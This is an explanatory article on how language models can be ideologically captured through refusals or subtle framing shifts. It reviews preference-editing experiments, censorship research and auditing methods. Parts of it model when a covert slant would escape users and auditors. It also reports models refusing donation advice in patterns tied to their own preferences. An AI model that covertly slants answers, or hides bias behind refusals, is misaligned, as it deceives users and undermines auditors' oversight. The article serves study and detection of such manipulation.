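# Subtle framing shifts and overt refusals as forms of ideological capture in language models

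## What refusals, framing shifts and ideological capture are

A language model is ideologically captured when a controlling party has altered it so that its answers serve that party's political doctrine. The controlling party, or installer, may be a state, an owner or the model's own developer. It can make the model refuse certain questions, or it can let the model answer everything but change what the answers stress, leave out and weigh, which is called a framing shift. Research on political censorship in language models has mostly looked at refusals, which are easy to recognise and count. More recent work starts from the suspicion that framing shifts are more serious, that an installer could produce them by editing a model's preferences, and that users and auditors would find them harder to notice.

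### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its languages, its knowledge and whatever leanings the writing contains. A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on example conversations that show the replies they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scoring system is often a second model trained on human raters' choices. When a member of the public uses the model in a chat, it also receives a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the operator that precedes the user's messages. Many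 services add guardrails, which are separate filters that inspect the prompt or the reply and can block either.

Someone who wants to install an ideology in a model can act before or after its release. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering of the training text, fine-tuning and preference training as ways to apply censorship before release, and restrictive prompts and guard systems as ways to apply it afterwards. A guardrail that only passes or blocks text can produce only refusals, whereas fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can change word choice and emphasis. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* that a small number of slanted fine-tuning examples changed a model's ideology, even on topics unrelated to the examples.

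Developers already use these methods openly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a system prompt that tells the model to give balanced information and use neutral terms, and reinforcement learning that rewards replies for matching written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A developer could write a partisan trait and reward it in the same way.

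States can also shape models' training data and outputs through rules. A Chinese national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in effect since November 2025. Under the standard, providers should drop any data source in which more than 5 percent of sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", filter all training data, and keep at least 90 percent of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks. Their models should refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to elicit illegal content, and answer all other questions. The standard is recommended and has no legal force, as ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* notes, but a provider that follows it must have its model respond to questions on many sensitive subjects.

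### One question, four answers

Suppose a city capped rents three years ago. Since then, rents in the capped flats have risen by 2 percent a year, compared with 6 percent before. Evictions have fallen by a fifth, and builders have started a quarter fewer new flats. A resident asks a model what the cap has done.

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | Rents in capped flats now rise by 2 percent a year, against 6 percent before. Evictions have fallen by a fifth. Builders have started a quarter fewer new flats. |
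| Refusal | I can't discuss housing policy. |
| Key fact omitted | Rents in capped flats now rise by 2 percent a year, against 6 percent before. Evictions have fallen by a fifth. |
| Same facts, reordered and reworded | Builders have started a quarter fewer new flats since the city imposed its cap. In the capped flats rents still climb by 2 percent a year, down from 6, and evictions have fallen by a fifth. |

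A *refusal* is a response that declines to give any substantive answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, count an apology alone or a generic deferral as a refusal, but not an apology followed by an answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish three forms of refusal: an error message in place of text, a canned denial that recurs word for word across different prompts, and a denial that the model composes itself. They assume that guardrails cause the first two and fine-tuning causes the third, so the form of a refusal is some evidence of where someone intervened.

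Many refusals, such as those to requests for bomb-making instructions, have nothing to do with politics. Noels and colleagues use the term *hard censorship* only for refusals, error messages and canned denials on political topics. In *soft censorship*, the model answers but leaves out or plays down key facts. One of their examples is a description of Stalin that never mentions accusations of genocide. To decide which facts an answer should contain, they ask many models about the same person and count an omission when a model leaves out a point that a set share of the others include. This method is practical, but because it only compares models with each other, it can't detect an omission that they all share.

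The fourth answer in the table changes the framing without omitting anything. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the classic definition in communication research, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a particular account of the problem, its causes, its moral character or its remedy. Salience can come from placement, repetition or a familiar symbol. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the text described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same expected toll. Only 22 percent preferred the same programme when the text said that 400 would die.

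A *framing shift* is a change in what an answer stresses, what it omits, how it words things or how it weighs tradeoffs, while it still answers the question. Entman treats omission as part of framing, so soft censorship is one kind of framing shift. It is a comparatively unsubtle kind, because a reader who knows the missing fact can point out that it is missing. Reordering is harder to spot because it leaves nothing out. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report on a speech. Saying that the speech went down well but contained controversial claims leaves a different impression from putting the claims first and the warm reception last.

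*Deflection* is a response that neither refuses nor answers, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call it avoidance in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. In their example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. Researchers classify such replies differently. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, put evasion and changes of subject under "soft moderation", while Noels and colleagues count a wholly off-topic reply as hard censorship. Yang and colleagues use the word "deflection" for whataboutism and false balance inside an answer. "Soft" rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

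Much of the published evidence concerns *state-aligned framing*, which advances a government's official account against the documented record. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the 1989 photograph of a man in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade. The answer contains no refusal, but it is false, and anyone who knows the photograph will recognize that. This is very different from the last row of the table, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

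### How a change of weights changes advice

When a user asks for advice, the answer also depends on how much weight the model gives each goal. For example, if policy A scores 7 on growth and 4 on equality, and policy B scores 5 on growth and 7 on equality, a model might recommend whichever has the higher weighted total.

| Weight on growth | Weight on equality | Policy A | Policy B | Recommended |
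|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 6.00 | B |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 5.95 | 5.70 | A |

The stated facts about the two policies are the same in both rows. A fact-checker would pass both answers, and a user who never sees the weights has no particular reason to ask about them.

With a weight of *w* on growth and 1 − *w* on equality, A totals 4 + 3*w* and B totals 7 − 2*w*, so A wins once *w* passes 0.6. Even a small move in the weight, from 0.59 to 0.61, therefore reverses the advice. A larger move, from 0.50 to 0.65, alters only those comparisons whose tipping point lies between the two values. A policy that is better on both counts wins before and after, so testing the altered model only on such lopsided choices would not reveal the change.

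Researchers can infer a model's preferences from its choices, since real models have no explicit setting for how much they favour growth. They fit a *utility* to each outcome, a number chosen so that the differences between utilities predict which outcome the model picks. *Preference editing* is further training, or an intervention inside the network, meant to change which outcomes the model favours. It is the obvious candidate for producing a shift like the one in the table, provided that the preferences a model shows in such choices also govern its advice and prose.

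### Capture and slant that nobody intended

A model can have an ideological slant that nobody intended. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models' assessments of political figures differ by developer and by the language of the prompt. Some of these differences may be deliberate policy, but some surely come from the text each model learned from, or from raters who rewarded what sounded reasonable to them. Entman likewise held that human communicators may make framing judgments consciously or unconsciously.

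A model counts as captured only if a controlling party has altered it to serve that party's doctrine, so an ideological lean alone is not enough. Some cases are borderline. Noels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when the prompt is in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when it is in Traditional Chinese. The likely cause is that the models were trained on web text shaped by Beijing's censorship, so developers need not have intended the result. Under the definition used here, this is inherited censorship rather than capture, although a user would struggle to tell the difference.

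Noels and colleagues say that intent is often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" whether or not the act was intentional. US procurement policy nonetheless rests partly on intent. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a 2025 executive order, says that developers shall not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Even a precise measurement of slant does not establish that a developer broke this rule, because it does not show intent.

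### The dispute over a neutral baseline

Calling an answer slanted means comparing it with an unslanted one, and people disagree about what that would be. Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer is unslanted. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. A true statement can also favour one side. If a user asks how much of the budget schools should get, a reply that gives the current share may read as an endorsement of it. Setting out both sides at equal length is also a problem when one is much less credible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces the difficulty to the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. He held that the three cannot all be met together and regarded neutrality of effect as hopeless. However, Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher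 Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose techniques for approximating it.

Phan and colleagues take a more practical approach and define bias as inconsistency. A strong opinion applied evenly doesn't count as bias, just as a person who dislikes all animals equally isn't prejudiced against cats. To test a model, they send it *paired prompts*, two requests that are identical except for the political side they concern, and compare how it treats them. Anthropic uses a similar method, checking whether a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one position but a few bullet points for its rival. These tests don't require anyone to decide which side is right. If a model writes a harsh critique of Christianity but balks at writing one of Islam, its treatment is uneven whatever the merits of either critique. Phan and colleagues also score helpfulness, because a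 model could pass a test of consistency alone by hedging equally about everything.

This is the better working standard of the two, but it has gaps that matter for capture. Someone has to decide which subjects are counterparts (Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan). A question about one government's conduct on one day in 1989 has no obvious counterpart, so the answer has to be compared with the documented record. A more troublesome gap is that the standard can miss the effect of the weights a model gives to different goals. A model that gives growth a weight of 0.65 in every comparison applies one rule to all policies, and it could write equally good essays for A and for B when asked. It would pass a test of paired essay requests, but its recommendations would still favour one side's policies in close cases.

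Other baselines also have problems. The executive order requires neutrality but, in the same clause, calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, which supporters of those programmes would probably not consider neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided emphasis as bias even when each fact is correct, and under its strict scoring even the company's own reference answers do not reach zero bias. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors instead asked users which answers seemed slanted to them. This method measures trust well enough but is nearly useless for detecting hidden framing, because a slant that users don't notice would be scored as neutral.

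An auditor can detect a framing shift without settling what neutral framing would be, by comparing a model with its earlier version. An auditor who has both versions can report, for example, that the model's answers on rent caps now open with construction figures. Outsiders often have only the later version.

### Four separate questions

The claim that subtle framing is the more effective form of capture bundles together several things that could be true or false independently.

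1. **Can an installer produce fine framing by editing preferences?** Getting a model to pick growth over equality in a forced choice is one result. Getting it to move the construction figure into the opening sentence, unprompted, is another.
2. **Do users miss it?** Yang and colleagues reason that a refusal tells users something is missing, so they can look elsewhere, while a fluent answer gives no such signal. This is plausible, but only experiments on readers can show how often they notice.
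3. **Do auditors miss it?** An auditor can send thousands of prompts where a user sees one reply. Phan and colleagues argue that each slanted technique is defensible on its own and that the pattern shows only in aggregate. If so, the feature that hides a slant from users may expose it to a patient auditor.
4. **Does it change minds?** Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience. A shift could escape everyone's notice and also leave everyone's opinion where it was.

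## Why someone in control of a model might prefer framing to refusal

The theoretical case for framing builds on Yang and colleagues' reasoning that a refusal alerts users in a way that a fluent answer does not. Someone who asks a model about a minister's corruption scandal and gets a refusal can ask another model, complain to the developer or trust the product less. Someone who gets a paragraph on the minister's achievements, with the scandal mentioned in the last sentence, has no particular reason to do any of these. The slanted answer also reaches the people whose beliefs the installer may want to influence.

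This argument depends on four premises: users notice refusals, noticing makes some of them look elsewhere or lose trust, they do not notice a slant, and a slant they do not notice still influences them. Political scientists who study censorship have good evidence on the first two and indirect evidence on the third. Evidence on the fourth comes mostly from experiments with readers of AI text.

### Hidden and visible censorship

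In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts sorts Chinese censorship into three kinds. *Fear* is the threat of punishment for speech. *Friction* makes information take more time or money to reach, and *flooding* buries it under distracting material. Fear works only if people know about the threat, but friction and flooding work on people who don't know they are being censored. In a representative survey of urban residents, only half of the internet users knew of the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites in China. Roberts adds that many people who run into censorship may blame a technical fault.

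Roberts (2014), in the dissertation *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, describes a restriction that only some users recognised. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results, and the government responded by letting only about a quarter of requests to Gmail through. Most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed that summer had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government had caused the slow speeds. A minority did know and kept using Google in defiance. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Throttling may not explain the whole fall, since some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu, but the two groups of users differed as the argument predicts.

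Open censorship also causes resentment. In surveys that Roberts cites, many Chinese users whose posts censors had removed reported anger rather than fear. In Roberts's own laboratory experiments, people who experienced censorship became less likely to support it. Too much repression can also reduce what a government knows about its population, as Roberts explains in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*. Similarly, a chatbot user who keeps meeting refusals may stop asking, and the installer then loses both an audience and a record of what people want to know.

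The best evidence that people look elsewhere comes from a study by Roberts and William Hobbs, which Roberts summarised for the commission. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts tracked posts tagged with a location in mainland China, where posting now required a virtual private network (VPN), a tool for getting round the block. The number of daily Instagram users in their sample fell to 53 percent of its earlier level. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Many of the new VPN users also joined Twitter, which China had blocked for years, and views of blocked political pages on Wikipedia jumped.

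Hobbs and Roberts argue that habit drove this, although people often cite it as a case of backlash. People wanted their photographs back, and the new Twitter users mostly followed entertainers and athletes at first. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and the risk of punishment is low. A model that has always refused to discuss a subject doesn't disrupt anyone's habits, so the study supports the argument about refusals less than it first seems to.

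In normal times, only about 3 to 5 percent of urban Chinese residents reported using a VPN. Many who knew they could get round the firewall said that they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much trouble. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang found that students who gained access to the uncensored internet became 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, and kept reading blocked sites after the incentives to do so ended. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, Chinese censorship works partly by suppressing demand for the information it restricts. Chatbot users can usually switch far more easily, since they may only need to open another model in a new browser tab. Still, a refusal may be enough to make a mildly curious user drop the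 subject.

### What exposure costs

In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) studied what happens when an audience can detect manipulation. They combined 17,551 approval ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys with daily data on what West German television news reported in 1989. Because only some parts of East Germany could receive West German television, and its coverage changed over time, they could compare people who were able to check state news against another source with people who were not. Those who could receive West German television strongly disapproved of the censored state news.

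The East German result concerns blatant distortion during a crisis, so it applies better to a model that denies a massacre than to one that reorders true facts. Like the East Germans who had Western television, chatbot users have access to other sources. But those East Germans could come across the conflicting report by watching the news, whereas a chatbot user has to think of asking a second source.

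Rulers seem to have learned to avoid exposure. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many modern autocrats survive by convincing the public that they are competent, whereas earlier dictators relied on terror. Among dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. They call open censorship "self-defeating" for modern autocrats because it would expose their need to hide the truth. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, instead co-opted shareholders in the main media companies, and the newspapers' supposedly independent boards did the censoring.

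On this theory, manipulation works only if the public fails to detect it, while an informed elite detects more of it. Guriev and Treisman tested this with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017, using completed higher education as a rough marker of the elite and comparing people within the same country and year. Where the press is not free, the general public was up to almost 8 percentage points more likely than the highly educated to say that their media had a lot of freedom. Where the press is free, the two groups were equally likely to say so, which suggests that educated people are not simply more cynical about the media everywhere. The gap is modest, though, and the polls can't establish that rulers chose hidden methods because they work better.

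How far this applies to language models depends on how similar the techniques are. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, Roberts counts rearranging search results as friction, and a model that moves an awkward fact to the end of its answer does much the same thing. But most friction keeps people away from material altogether, while a framing shift gives it to them in altered form. People may overlook a missing web page more easily than a lopsided paragraph they have just read.

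### The choice as a calculation

The installer's choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *B* be the influence gained if a slant goes unnoticed, *u* the chance that it does, and *C* the cost if someone exposes it. The expected value of framing is then

*u* × *B* − (1 − *u*) × *C*.

A refusal is visible from the start, so its value, *R*, is roughly fixed. *R* is the gain from users who drop the subject minus the loss from those who get annoyed or go elsewhere. Framing is the better choice when *u* is greater than (*R* + *C*) / (*B* + *C*). The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

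| Situation | *B* | *u* | *C* | Value of framing | *R* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant is hard to expose | 10 | 0.90 | 20 | 7.0 | 2 | Framing |
| Slant is easier to expose | 10 | 0.60 | 20 | −2.0 | 2 | Refusal |
| Easier to expose, but little to lose | 10 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.0 | 2 | Framing |
| Very faint slant | 3 | 0.97 | 20 | 2.3 | 2 | Framing, narrowly |
| Installer wants a visible limit | 10 | 0.90 | 20 | 7.0 | 8 | Refusal |

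With the values in the first row, framing is the better choice only if its chance of going unnoticed is above 73 percent. A company that sells its model to businesses around the world has a lot to lose and should be more cautious than a state whose citizens have no other model to use. Making a slant subtler raises the chance that it survives but presumably also lowers its influence, a tradeoff that the verbal argument hides. If the influence in the row for the very faint slant fell from 3 to 2.5, refusal would be the better choice.

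The chance *u* also has to account for everyone who might expose the slant, and one determined researcher could find it even if most ordinary users miss it. Suppose each outside auditor independently has a 2 percent chance of finding the slant and publicising it convincingly. With 15 auditors, the chance that all of them fail is 74 percent, which is just high enough to make framing the better choice in the first row. With 16, it is 72 percent, and refusal is better. Real auditors often run similar tests, so their chances are not independent and *u* would fall more slowly as auditors are added. An installer would also keep any influence it had gained before the exposure, which the formula ignores. Guriev and Treisman's autocrats buy off or censor their informed elite. An installer would find it difficult to do either to foreign researchers who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

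The formula also assumes that manipulation stops working once people know about it. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, start from the opposite assumption, that citizens know exactly how much their government censors. In their model a citizen begins with a probability *p* that things are going well, and does what the government wants only if that probability is at least *x*. The government blocks bad news with probability *q*. A citizen who hears no bad news then puts the probability that things are going well at

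*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

Suppose the probability that things are going well is *p* = 0.4, and the citizen complies only if they believe it is at least *x* = 0.5. Without censorship, bad news always gets out, so the citizen complies only in the 40 percent of cases where things are going well. If the government blocks two-thirds of bad news, the citizen hears none 80 percent of the time, and hearing none raises the probability to exactly 0.5. The citizen therefore complies twice as often, despite knowing the rate of censorship. If the government blocks any more, hearing no bad news is no longer enough to persuade the citizen. By the same logic, a moderate slant that everyone knows about could still have some influence on users who have no better source, though chatbot users often do have one.

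### Why an installer might still refuse

Some people in control of a model want others to notice their influence. UC Irvine School of Law's *Fear or Friction?* (2014), the announcement of a lecture by Roberts, describes how censorship can show people which topics a government objects to, so that they censor themselves. The Nazis burned books in public squares, and Guriev and Treisman interpret such displays as intimidation. *Twisted tongue*, an article on Chinese propaganda, describes a related theory that "hard" propaganda is meant to demonstrate the regime's strength by being crude. Gehlbach and colleagues likewise find that uninformative propaganda can make sense for a government that can fall back on repression.

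A chatbot's refusal is probably a weak deterrent by itself. Fear works when people expect punishment, and according to Roberts the Chinese government mostly uses it against journalists, activists and others with a large following. Ordinary users may still learn from a refusal where the official limits lie, which is useful to a state but much less useful to a company owner who wants to shift votes and has no police to enforce those limits.

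Refusals can also be less revealing than the argument for framing assumes. Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* lists five tactics that censors use to reduce outrage, including hiding the censorship and reinterpreting it, for instance by describing it in benign terms. Reinterpretation is easy with language models because they already refuse many requests for safety reasons. A user who asks about a banned protest and reads that the model avoids "harmful content" may take this for an ordinary precaution. Guriev and Treisman note that Russia's government has similarly presented censorship as protection from extremism and child pornography.

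A refusal also gives critics no false statement to quote. If a model calls the Tiananmen tank photograph a military parade, a single screenshot can embarrass its developer. This is a good reason to prefer refusal to crude state-aligned framing, but little reason to prefer it to subtle framing, which need not contain a false statement either.

However, being caught using subtle framing may harm a developer more than having an open rule would. A developer that announces "our model does not discuss candidates" can defend the rule in public, and its users know about it. Secretly training a model to favour one candidate deceives users, even if every sentence the model writes is true. The US procurement order on "woke AI" similarly distinguishes open from hidden partisanship. The East German ratings make it plausible that blatant distortion would cause a large loss of trust. It is much less clear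 that people would be as angry about a change of emphasis, partly because the developer could call it an editorial choice.

Refusals are also easier to install than slanted framing. A filter can start blocking a name within minutes of a scandal, and it does roughly what its operator expects. Changing how a model weighs and words things generally takes training, and the effects may spread to subjects the operator wanted to leave alone. An operator in a hurry may therefore choose a filter even if it would prefer to change the framing.

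Finally, a visible refusal can hide a one-sided policy. Suppose one user asks a model for a poem mocking the president, and the model replies that it does not write satire about politicians. It then writes a poem mocking the opposition leader for another user. The first user sees what looks like a general rule, and neither user can tell that the model treats the two sides differently, so whoever controls the model gets a hidden bias without using framing. An auditor with paired prompts can expose this bias more easily than slanted framing, though, because counting refusals is simpler than judging which of two poems is harsher.

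## Experiments that edit a model's stated preferences

Someone trying to instil an ideology in a model could save a great deal of work by editing its preferences. They would change which outcomes the model favours, and its advice and prose might then shift to match, without anyone having to write slanted answers on every subject. Researchers have shown in one small model that training can change its choices, but whether its prose changes too is mostly untested.

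### How researchers measure a preference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured preferences with forced choices. Each prompt describes two states of the world and asks which one the model would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a national carbon tax in the United States. They usually asked a model each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models keep answering "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which they interpret as indifference. The fitted utilities predict held-out choices better with this correction.

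To turn choices into numbers, they fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that psychologists have long used for comparisons. It treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The outcome with the higher draw wins, so the chance that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. When the two means are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The choice becomes more predictable as the gap between the means widens and less predictable as the variances grow.

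Suppose *x* is a policy that favours growth, *y* is one that favours equality, and the denominator is 1. If the gap between the means is +0.2, the model chooses growth about 58 percent of the time. If an installer moves the gap to −0.2, the rate falls to about 42 percent. No single answer reveals the change. One answer from the old version and one from the new will differ 51 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for two answers from the old version.

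An auditor would need about 155 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detection is easier if the edit affects many comparisons, because the auditor can pool answers across questions. The effect on the public could still be large. If a million people asked the new version this one question, almost 160,000 more of them would get the answer that favours equality.

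### Rewriting preferences to match a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to work out a common position on a contested issue. They simulated the assembly with Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each question, they drew six citizen profiles from 2023 US census data, each listing age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state, and randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican. The model answered the question in the role of each citizen, and the share of the six who voted for an option became the target probability for that option.

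These citizens vote but don't deliberate, so the result is closer to a small opinion poll. The researchers also built political decisions into it. They included no independents, and they told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies but simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. They may have had good reasons for this wording (perhaps the model otherwise exaggerated one party and softened the other), but it means a few words in a prompt help decide what counts as the balanced position.

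Simulated voters may also be poor substitutes for real ones. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), nine open-weight models replayed 39,820 policy choices by 1,991 people in Chile. The models shrank the differences between people's preferences, and the political pattern in their answers depended on the prompt.

With six votes per question, the target can only move in steps of about 17 percentage points, slightly more than the whole shift from 58 to 42 percent. Errors in individual targets partly cancel out because each outcome appears in many questions. An installer could avoid the problem by writing the target probabilities by hand, since the training method doesn't require them to come from an assembly and would work just as well with targets from a party committee.

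The model that Mazeika and colleagues edited was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 10,196 questions. If *p* is the target probability for option A, training minimises

−*p* × log P(A) − (1 − *p*) × log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters. When the two add up to 1, this quantity is lowest if P(A) equals *p*. So if four of the six citizens voted for A, training pushes the model towards choosing A 67 percent of the time, rather than every time. In principle, this allows quite fine adjustments.

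To preserve the model's general abilities, a second term in the training penalises changes in the network's internal activity when it processes ordinary instruction-following text. This would also help someone installing new preferences keep the model's other behaviour unchanged, but for the same reason it may limit how far those preferences spread into ordinary prose.

On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The test questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The result therefore shows that the edit extends to new pairings of familiar outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about new subjects. Agreement also depends only on which option the model favours. A shift from 58 to 42 percent would count the same as a shift from 58 to 5, so the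 test can't show whether an installer could control the size of a small adjustment.

Mazeika and colleagues also plotted the edited model's preferences over US policies next to those of simulated politicians, and they report less political bias. Those preferences also came from forced choices.

Mazeika and colleagues ran one test on free text, which measured what they call utility maximisation. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and counted how often the reply named the option with the highest fitted utility. The rate was 36.6 percent before the edit and 30.0 percent after it. They conclude that the edited model still mostly uses its utilities. But the edit may have changed the A-or-B answers more thoroughly than the free replies, which would also lower the match between them. The rate exceeded 60 percent in the largest unedited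 models, so an edit might carry over better in a more capable model. Even so, naming a painting is very different from deciding which fact about a rent cap to put first.

### Whether the measurements hold up

These early results come from one small model, one target and one training method. Later researchers have tested the measurements much more than the editing, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the assembly experiment.

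The basic measurement replicates. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four domains. The fits correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and 92.1 percent for political policies. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, Zhou and Ackerman also reproduced some of the original study's more disturbing findings, such as models rating people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

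The main criticism is that the measured preferences depend on the task the model is doing when it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences stayed stable when they translated the questions, changed the option labels or put unrelated software logs before the questions, but none of these changes altered the purpose of the choice. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models forced choices, either in isolation or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script.

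The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two contexts. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios may exaggerate the instability because, unlike the changes in rank, they become erratic when an outcome's utility is close to zero.

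A finding that a model ranks saving lives above receiving money is therefore fairly reliable. A finding that it slightly prefers growth to equality is much less reliable, because a change of context can easily reverse a close comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Mazeika and colleagues edited, was the most stable of the five models, but 44 percent of outcomes still changed rank. An installer who trains a model on bare A-or-B questions can't assume that the new preferences will hold when the model writes a news article. Auditors who test only with bare questions can't assume this either.

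### From choosing to writing

Even without editing, the side a model takes depends partly on how the user words the question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models multiple-choice and open-ended political questions. Swapping a contested term for its rival, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", reversed the side that open-weight models took in 16.9 percent of matched pairs. Building a political assumption into the question also moved the answers towards that assumption, especially in free text. A model's preference on bare A-or-B questions may therefore be a poor guide to what it writes for a user whose wording leans one way.

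Advice is a more promising target for someone trying to install a preference in a model. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which entity they preferred in every pair from a set of 72. In separate queries, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is partly unsurprising because the questions are so similar, but the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91 when the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, which is closer to the advice a real donor might want.

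All five models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities that they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on their highest-ranked entities, they almost always described the choice as a personal decision, but more than a quarter of their refusals for the lowest-ranked entities cited neutrality instead. This complicates any plan to use preference editing as a less noticeable alternative to refusals, because the edit might also change the pattern of refusals, which an auditor can count.

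Slama and colleagues found correlations, but did not change any preference to see whether the advice changed too. They also found that preferences had little effect on how well the models performed. When a correct answer on a reading test would earn a donation for some entity, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities, and only some models showed the expected pattern. They found no effect on harder, multi-step tasks, but ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

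Zhou and Ackerman used writing tasks to test the same gap between preferences and behaviour. They asked their seven models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, one promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which piece was better without seeing the promises. They also ran comparisons with other kinds of prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality at all.

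| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced the better piece |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | Promises a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Contains no such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The rate for preferred outcomes was indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

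Zhou and Ackerman used the preferences that models already had as incentives for quality. They did not edit any preferences, and the judges did not score political slant, so the result does not prove that editing preferences can't affect prose. A model could write an equally good essay on rent control whatever the prize, and still put the construction figures first because it had learned to favour growth.

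The two studies are compatible if a preference affects an answer mainly when the answer is about the things preferred. Donation advice is about the entities in the ranking, whereas a translation is unrelated to the prize attached to it. If so, a model edited to favour growth should recommend growth policies more often, and might describe them more warmly, without working harder for a sponsor who funds those policies. Recommendations are most likely to change because they are choices, while emphasis and omission are further removed from what the training rewards.

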